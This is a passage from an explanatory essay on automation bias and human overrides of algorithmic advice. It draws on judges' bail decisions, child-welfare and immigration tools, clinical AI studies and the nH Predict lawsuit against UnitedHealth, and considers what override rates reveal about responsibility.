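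| Thinking first | Yes | Her own view, with no new evidence | More time and effort on every case | Not secured |
| Defeaters | Yes | A reason to doubt the system | Less effort to justify an override | Not secured |
| Independent roles | Yes | What she finds herself | Nothing, as she has no advice to override | Yes, if the rules give her finding weight |

The hidden reversal in version 4 could occur with almost any of these screens. The rest of the software and the agency's rules determine whether the caseworker's choice takes effect, and a test of the screen alone would not cover them.

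A better screen also cannot protect a doctor from punishment. Buijsman and colleagues report that doctors who prescribe more opioids than NarxCare advises can get a reputation as overprescribers and may risk their licences or even prosecution. A note about the vet's prescriptions would help such a doctor see that the score was wrong, but she might still be afraid to overrule it. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted the reliability of tools that predict reoffending, but preferred to use them because this reduced their own professional risk.

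What an employer holds people accountable for may matter as much as the design. Jovchevski and colleagues describe experiments by Skitka and colleagues in which people made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance, but not when they were accountable only for a separate tracking task. This suggests changing the target in version 2 so that it measures how many of the caseworker's decisions turn out to be correct, instead of counting overrides against her. The agency would then have to recheck a sample of her decisions, including those in which she agreed with the system.

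## How people use their power to depart from AI advice at work

In version 2 of the disability case, overriding the system counts against a target the caseworker has to meet. Experiments with volunteers cannot show how much such a target matters, because volunteers have no job to lose. In field studies, researchers observe people who could lose their jobs, such as child-welfare workers and insurance staff, as well as judges, who may have to face voters. The results of field studies are harder to interpret because researchers cannot control who gets which case or what else changes in the office.

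### Judges and risk scores

American judges often see an algorithm's estimate of how likely a defendant is to miss court or commit another crime. They may disregard it, and many do, and their own decision takes effect. The American Constitution Society (2018) reported that risk tools in Kentucky and Virginia recommended less incarceration for a large share of defendants but hardly changed incarceration rates. Some judges followed the recommendations far more closely than others.

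Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied whether judges improved bail decisions by overriding an algorithm's recommendations. Bail decisions are hard to evaluate because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. They developed statistical methods to deal with this and found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most judges would have done about as well by choosing at random which recommendations to reject. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a small fraction of judges outperformed the algorithm, and the decisions came from one American city, starting in October 2016.

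This is bad news for anyone who relies on human review to catch errors. But the study measured accuracy, and a judge might reject a recommendation for another reason, such as that the defendant would lose his job if he stayed in jail. The result does not excuse the judges either, because a judge whose override turned out badly had an effective alternative in following the advice.

In a 2025 paper, the economist Alex Albright examined why recommendations influence judges. Kentucky gave judges bail recommendations in some cases but not others. As McKay explains in *Who decides?* (2025), the algorithm's predictions did not change, so the recommendations gave judges no new information about the risk. Yet they made lenient bail decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences of a mistake for the judge. If a released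 defendant is arrested again, a judge who followed the recommendation can point to it, while one who went against it has to defend the decision alone.

Albright says only that the results are consistent with this explanation. The recommendations may also have shown judges what the state wanted, or saved them the trouble of turning a score into a decision. If Albright is right, though, a system can put pressure on people even without a target or formal penalty.

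Electoral pressure can also affect whether judges follow an algorithm's advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rate of misconduct before trial hardly changed. The advice is unlikely to have been better for those few weeks. The judges may have wanted to be able to point to the algorithm if they were criticized, or they may simply have wanted to look tough on crime, which detaining these defendants would also have achieved.

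### When the advice is wrong or changes

Most people who work with AI advice have less independence than a judge. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports about children need an investigation. A tool gave each report a risk score, but a technical fault made some scores wrong. The workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it, a rule like the one in version 2. They also had other information about the family, which the caseworker might not have if a hospital letter were missing from the file.

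American immigration officers used a tool that recommended whether to detain or release people. In June 2017, it stopped recommending release. *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that officers became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain, although the tool now made that recommendation much more often. Officers could still choose release, but supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they did. The detainees had presumably not become more dangerous overnight, so officers probably did not agree with the tool simply because its advice was good. Some may have trusted it too much, and others may have taken the new recommendations as an instruction from the agency.

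People who cannot override an AI system sometimes find another way to change the outcome. Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021), in *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?*, interviewed loan consultants at a bank where a system made the lending decisions. The consultants could not change its decisions, but some altered the data they entered to get the result they wanted. Their disagreement would not have appeared in an override log. Altering the data is a poor substitute for an override, because the consultant has to falsify a record and the bank cannot learn that its system was making mistakes. But a consultant who does it has more control over the outcome than the official procedure suggests, and so bears more responsibility for it.

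*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI system at 15 clinics in Nairobi. The system warned of possible mistakes but left the decision to the clinician. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the system. These clinicians had good reason to take its advice, though OpenAI supplied the model and helped write the study.

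Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres who looked for precancerous growths in the bowel. After the centres introduced AI, doctors found a growth in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4 per cent before. Another change at the same time may explain the fall, but if the doctors had lost skill, they would also have become less able to tell when the AI was wrong and they should override it.

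### The nH Predict case

A lawsuit in Minnesota concerns the use of a tool called nH Predict for patients who leave hospital but still need nursing or rehabilitation. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, under which a private insurer provides the benefits of Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people. The insurer decides whether to pay for a stay in a nursing facility, both before and during the stay. UnitedHealth's plans gave this work to a company called naviHealth in July 2019, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought naviHealth in 2020.

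According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), nH Predict estimates a patient's length of stay, likely recovery, amount of therapy and need for help at home. The companies say that two groups of clinicians then make the coverage decisions. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care, but only the roughly 122 medical directors, who are physicians, can deny it. A coordinator who cannot tell whether a stay is medically necessary refers the case to a medical director. The companies say that no medical director relies on nH Predict to deny coverage.

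Formally, this is the reverse of version 2. A coordinator can approve more time on her own if she thinks a patient needs it, but refusing it takes a second person. The plaintiffs claim that pressure from managers undermined this protection. In November 2023, the health news outlet STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep stays within 3 per cent of the days nH Predict projected, and had tightened the limit to 1 per cent for 2023. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* reports that STAT based the 1 per cent figure on internal documents.

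One per cent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours, so a coordinator could hardly depart from the projection if the target applied to each patient. If it applied to an average, she could offset one patient's long stay with another's short one, but the patient with the short stay might then lose needed care.

The plaintiffs allege in their *Amended Complaint* (2024) that the companies disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the projections. Former employees told STAT that the emphasis shifted from helping patients to making money after the takeover, according to Thubron's *UnitedHealthcare accused of using AI that denies critical medical care coverage*. UnitedHealth Group denies the allegations about the 1 per cent target and the discipline in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). Its subsidiary Optum says the tool only helps staff, families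 and facilities to plan care, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

Even if physicians decide every denial independently, the tool could still influence who loses coverage. The companies acknowledge that coordinators use it to help set dates for reviewing a patient's stay. An early review gives physicians an early chance to deny coverage. The companies say coordinators use their own clinical judgement to set these dates, but a target like the one STAT described would make that harder.

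The first named patient in the suit, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims* summarises the complaint's account. The insurer decided that he was safe to go home, although a therapist's notes described his muscles as paralysed and weak. He paid about $150,000 to stay in the facility until he died a year later.

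The complaint's best-known claim is that nH Predict has a "90 per cent error rate". That figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and according to the complaint only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. At those rates, out of 10,000 patients refused coverage, about 20 would appeal and 18 would win. The other 9,980 might have had much weaker cases or been too ill to appeal. The figure is a good reason to investigate the denials, but it doesn't show how many were wrong.

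The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This is stronger evidence that something changed, but UnitedHealth acquired the tool and a new set of reviewers at the same time, so the increase alone doesn't establish which was responsible.

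No court has yet decided whether nH Predict replaced the clinicians. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the contract claims continue because UnitedHealth had promised in its own documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The case therefore depends on how much the humans contributed, a question similar to the one the Amsterdam court asked about Uber's staff.

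In March 2026, the court ordered the companies to hand over documents about the tool's purpose, including whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions. They must also disclose how they have evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors since November 2017. As of September 2026, the court had not certified the case as a class action. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to identify their expert evidence. Plaintiffs in a separate suit accuse another insurer, Humana, of using nH Predict in place of doctors, according to Humana's *Answer to Amended Complaint* (2025).

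### Why overrides might be rare

Suppose the benefits agency finds that caseworkers override its system in only 2 per cent of cases. The advice may be good, so they seldom disagree with it. They may defer to the system without checking it, perhaps because of automation bias. Or they may disagree with the advice but follow it anyway because overriding it is too difficult or risky. The agency could therefore cite the figure as proof that its system works, even as a claimant's lawyer used it to argue that nobody is free to reject the advice.

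The table lists evidence that would help to distinguish these explanations, with the field study that comes closest to providing each kind.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is good | Independent reviewers who have not seen the recommendation usually reach the same conclusion | The review of clinic visits in Nairobi |
| People defer | They keep agreeing when the advice is wrong or changes for no good reason, and seldom open the file | Immigration officers after June 2017 |
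| Overriding is punished | Overrides become more or less common when the penalty changes and the advice does not | Judges before and after an election |

The reviewers would need a random sample of all cases. Appeals are a poor substitute, as the nH Predict figures show, and so are overrides alone, because they leave out every system mistake the caseworker accepted. To check whether caseworkers defer to the system, the agency could have them record their own decision in some cases before they see the system's. If they often abandon a correct decision afterwards, good advice cannot explain the change, but fear of a penalty for overriding the system might. The agency could test that by removing the penalty in a few offices.

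If STAT's figures are right, the change in naviHealth's target from 3 to 1 per cent would be a useful natural experiment. If stays moved closer to the projections in 2023 while the tool and the mix of patients remained the same, neither better advice nor any existing habit of deference among staff could explain the change. The disciplinary records would also be useful, particularly if they showed that managers punished coordinators for long stays that a physician later judged necessary. Georgetown Law lists a joint motion of February 2026 about keeping documents sealed, so the public may never see some of this evidence.

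The explanations can also all be true at once. A coordinator might follow the projections at first because she fears missing a target, then find that they are usually reasonable, and after a year stop checking them. A manager who then abolished the target might see no increase in overrides and wrongly conclude that the target had never mattered.

### From override rates to responsibility

An override rate summarizes many decisions, but blame for any one decision depends on what the person could do, knew and cared about at the time. A caseworker who has never overridden the system may have been able to do so all along. Another who has overridden it fifty times may have had no effective alternative the next time, because a new supervisor refused to approve the override.

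Records are also poor evidence of motive. Two coordinators might each refer a patient to a medical director on the day nH Predict suggested, one because she doubted he still needed care and the other because she was afraid of missing her target, and their files could be identical. Interviews might reveal the difference, but anyone facing blame has an obvious reason to say she was afraid.

Data also cannot determine when a harm becomes unbearable. A study might establish that one coordinator in twenty lost her job after missing the target, but whether a coordinator should run that risk for a patient who still needs care is a moral question.

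Data can provide more evidence about the organisation. If the agency's own figures show that supervisors reject nearly every override, its managers know that caseworkers cannot protect claimants from the system's mistakes. The managers would then be to blame for continuing to present those caseworkers as a safeguard, regardless of what any one caseworker thought when she clicked "stop".
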